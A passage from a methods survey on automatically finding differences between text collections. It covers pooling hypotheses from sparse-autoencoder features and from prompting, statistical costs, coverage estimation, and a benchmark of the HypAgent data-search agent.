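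Carlson compares the results with the original researchers' findings rather than with the output of a prompting method or HypotheSAEs. All 138 emails would fit in one prompt, and a current model might well notice most of the same habits. The framework's clearest advantage is its explicit limit on false discoveries. To check whether k is too large, Carlson suggests assigning texts to the two groups at random and counting the discoveries, all of which must be false. An analyst using prompting could do the same check by running a proposer and validator on shuffled sets.

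### Two lists, one test

Pooling the hypotheses from both methods is the simplest combination because neither method has to change. The analyst runs both on the same texts and tests all the hypotheses together.

1. Set aside some texts for testing, and run each route on the rest.
2. Put all the hypotheses in the same format and remove any sign of which route produced them.
3. Have one model annotate the test texts for every hypothesis. Using SAE activations for one list and annotations for the other would make the comparison unfair.
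4. Merge hypotheses whose annotations nearly always agree, even if their wording differs.
5. Test each remaining hypothesis on its own, with a correction for the length of the combined list. Then put them all in one regression.

Testing 40 hypotheses instead of 20 lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0025 to 0.00125, which raises the number of texts needed by only about 11%. But each text needs twice as many annotations, so the total number of annotations is about 2.2 times as large. For a property found in 6% of one set and 3% of the other, the total rises from 57,000 to about 126,000.

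If a hypothesis is significant on its own but not in the joint regression, other hypotheses on the combined list probably overlap with it. Two near-duplicates can both lose significance, so the analyst should also compare how well the lists predict the label separately and together. Suppose the AUC is 0.68 for the features list and 0.67 for the prompted list. A combined AUC of 0.69 would mean the lists are largely redundant, while 0.74 would mean each adds something. In the joint regression for WIMHF and ICAI, the lists appeared only partly redundant.

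The overlap between the two methods' findings can also be used to estimate roughly what share of the real differences they found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by making two catches and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose learned features reveal 15 real differences and prompting reveals 12, with 9 in common. The estimated total is 15 × 12 / 9 = 20, and the combined list contains 18 of them. If only 3 were in common, the estimated total would be 60, and the combined list would contain 24.

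This calculation assumes that the two routes find differences independently. In practice, both find obvious differences more easily, which increases the overlap and makes coverage look better than it is. The problem is worse if the lists have a common source. Xu and colleagues matched their two lists by hand and found that seven of the ten hypotheses about lessons and eight of the ten about speeches appeared in both. Both lists came from the same SAE, so the high overlap gives no information about differences that the SAE's dictionary lacks.

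Pooling the lists of differences found by learned features and by direct prompting can fill gaps in either list, but it can't recover a difference that both methods miss. A mistake by the annotating model affects both lists.

### Agents that search the data

An agent can choose its next step after seeing the result of the last one. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests this approach to finding hypotheses, but on tables of numbers and categories instead of texts. Its benchmark has 15 simulated datasets, each with 53 to 65 variables and one to ten million rows, with 351 planted effects in total. A planted effect might be that customers who have bought nothing for more than 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave.

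The paper's agent, HypAgent, can't read millions of rows, so it queries them with code. It repeats a cycle of four steps.

1. A language model proposes variables that might affect the outcome.
2. A quick check on a sample measures how much of the unexplained variation each variable accounts for: s(T) = Var(E[r | T]) / Var(r). Here T is the variable, and r is the part of the outcome that the accepted hypotheses don't explain. The agent continues with the highest-scoring variable.
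3. The agent examines this variable in the full dataset, looking for thresholds, subgroups and confounders, and writes a precise hypothesis.
4. A regression removes what the accepted hypotheses explain, and the next cycle works on the remainder.

In the scores below, precision is the share of a method's hypotheses that held up when the evaluator changed the variables in the simulation. Recall is the share of planted effects that the method found. A hypothesis counted only if it gave the right conditions and direction for the effect and its size to within 10%. Every method in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

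| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Predictive model selects variables, language model writes hypotheses | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| AutoDiscovery, an agent that looks for surprising results | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Language model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| ReAct, a simpler agent | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

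The third method resembles the feature-based approach, and the language model without code resembles direct prompting. HypAgent outperformed both, which is encouraging for combined designs, but no baseline used an SAE or embeddings, and none was run on text.

Part of the approach could carry over to text, because an SAE also produces a table. Removing what earlier hypotheses explain would help reduce repetition, such as the many complaints about restaurant staff in HypotheSAEs' list. Without this step, HypAgent produced 69% more duplicates. HypoGeniC and VibeCheck already do something similar by returning to cases their hypotheses fail to explain.

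Careful refinement may be more valuable. Removing it lowered HypAgent's F1 by 0.34, far more than removing any other step. Of the 172 effects that the full agent missed, it had found a relevant variable for 119 but got the form or size of the effect wrong. A text method could make the same kind of mistake if it detected that raters dislike refusals but not that this depends on whether the request was harmful.

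Searching a table of SAE features would also be harder than the benchmark task. The benchmark's variables have meaningful names, while the labels on SAE features may be wrong. HypAgent's F1 fell from 0.61 with 50 variables to 0.45 with 100, and SAE dictionaries often have thousands of features. Its F1 also rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with ten million, and few text corpora are that large.

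#### Features as tools

Some systems already use SAE features in an automated search. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) improves the label of a single feature. It retrieves texts that activate the feature, tries short phrases, and changes the feature's activation to see how the model's output changes. It then revises the label and tests it again. This could reduce labelling errors in the feature-based approach, but it can't add a feature that the SAE lacks.

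*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reverses the usual order by starting with labels. An automated procedure first labels recurring writing habits in a collection of generated books. The researchers then use these labels to find matching features in a dictionary of 82,944, and test the matches by intervening on the model. This avoids naming thousands of features, but if the first step misses a habit, there is no label to guide the search for its features.

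Neither system compares two sets of texts. An agent built for this comparison could count a feature in both sets, use embeddings to find similar texts, and request annotations only for promising hypotheses. The closest example that works on text is Sengupta and colleagues' agent, which found the confounder in the speeches. An agent that can run hundreds of checks will find many patterns due to chance, so it should not have access to the texts reserved for the final test.
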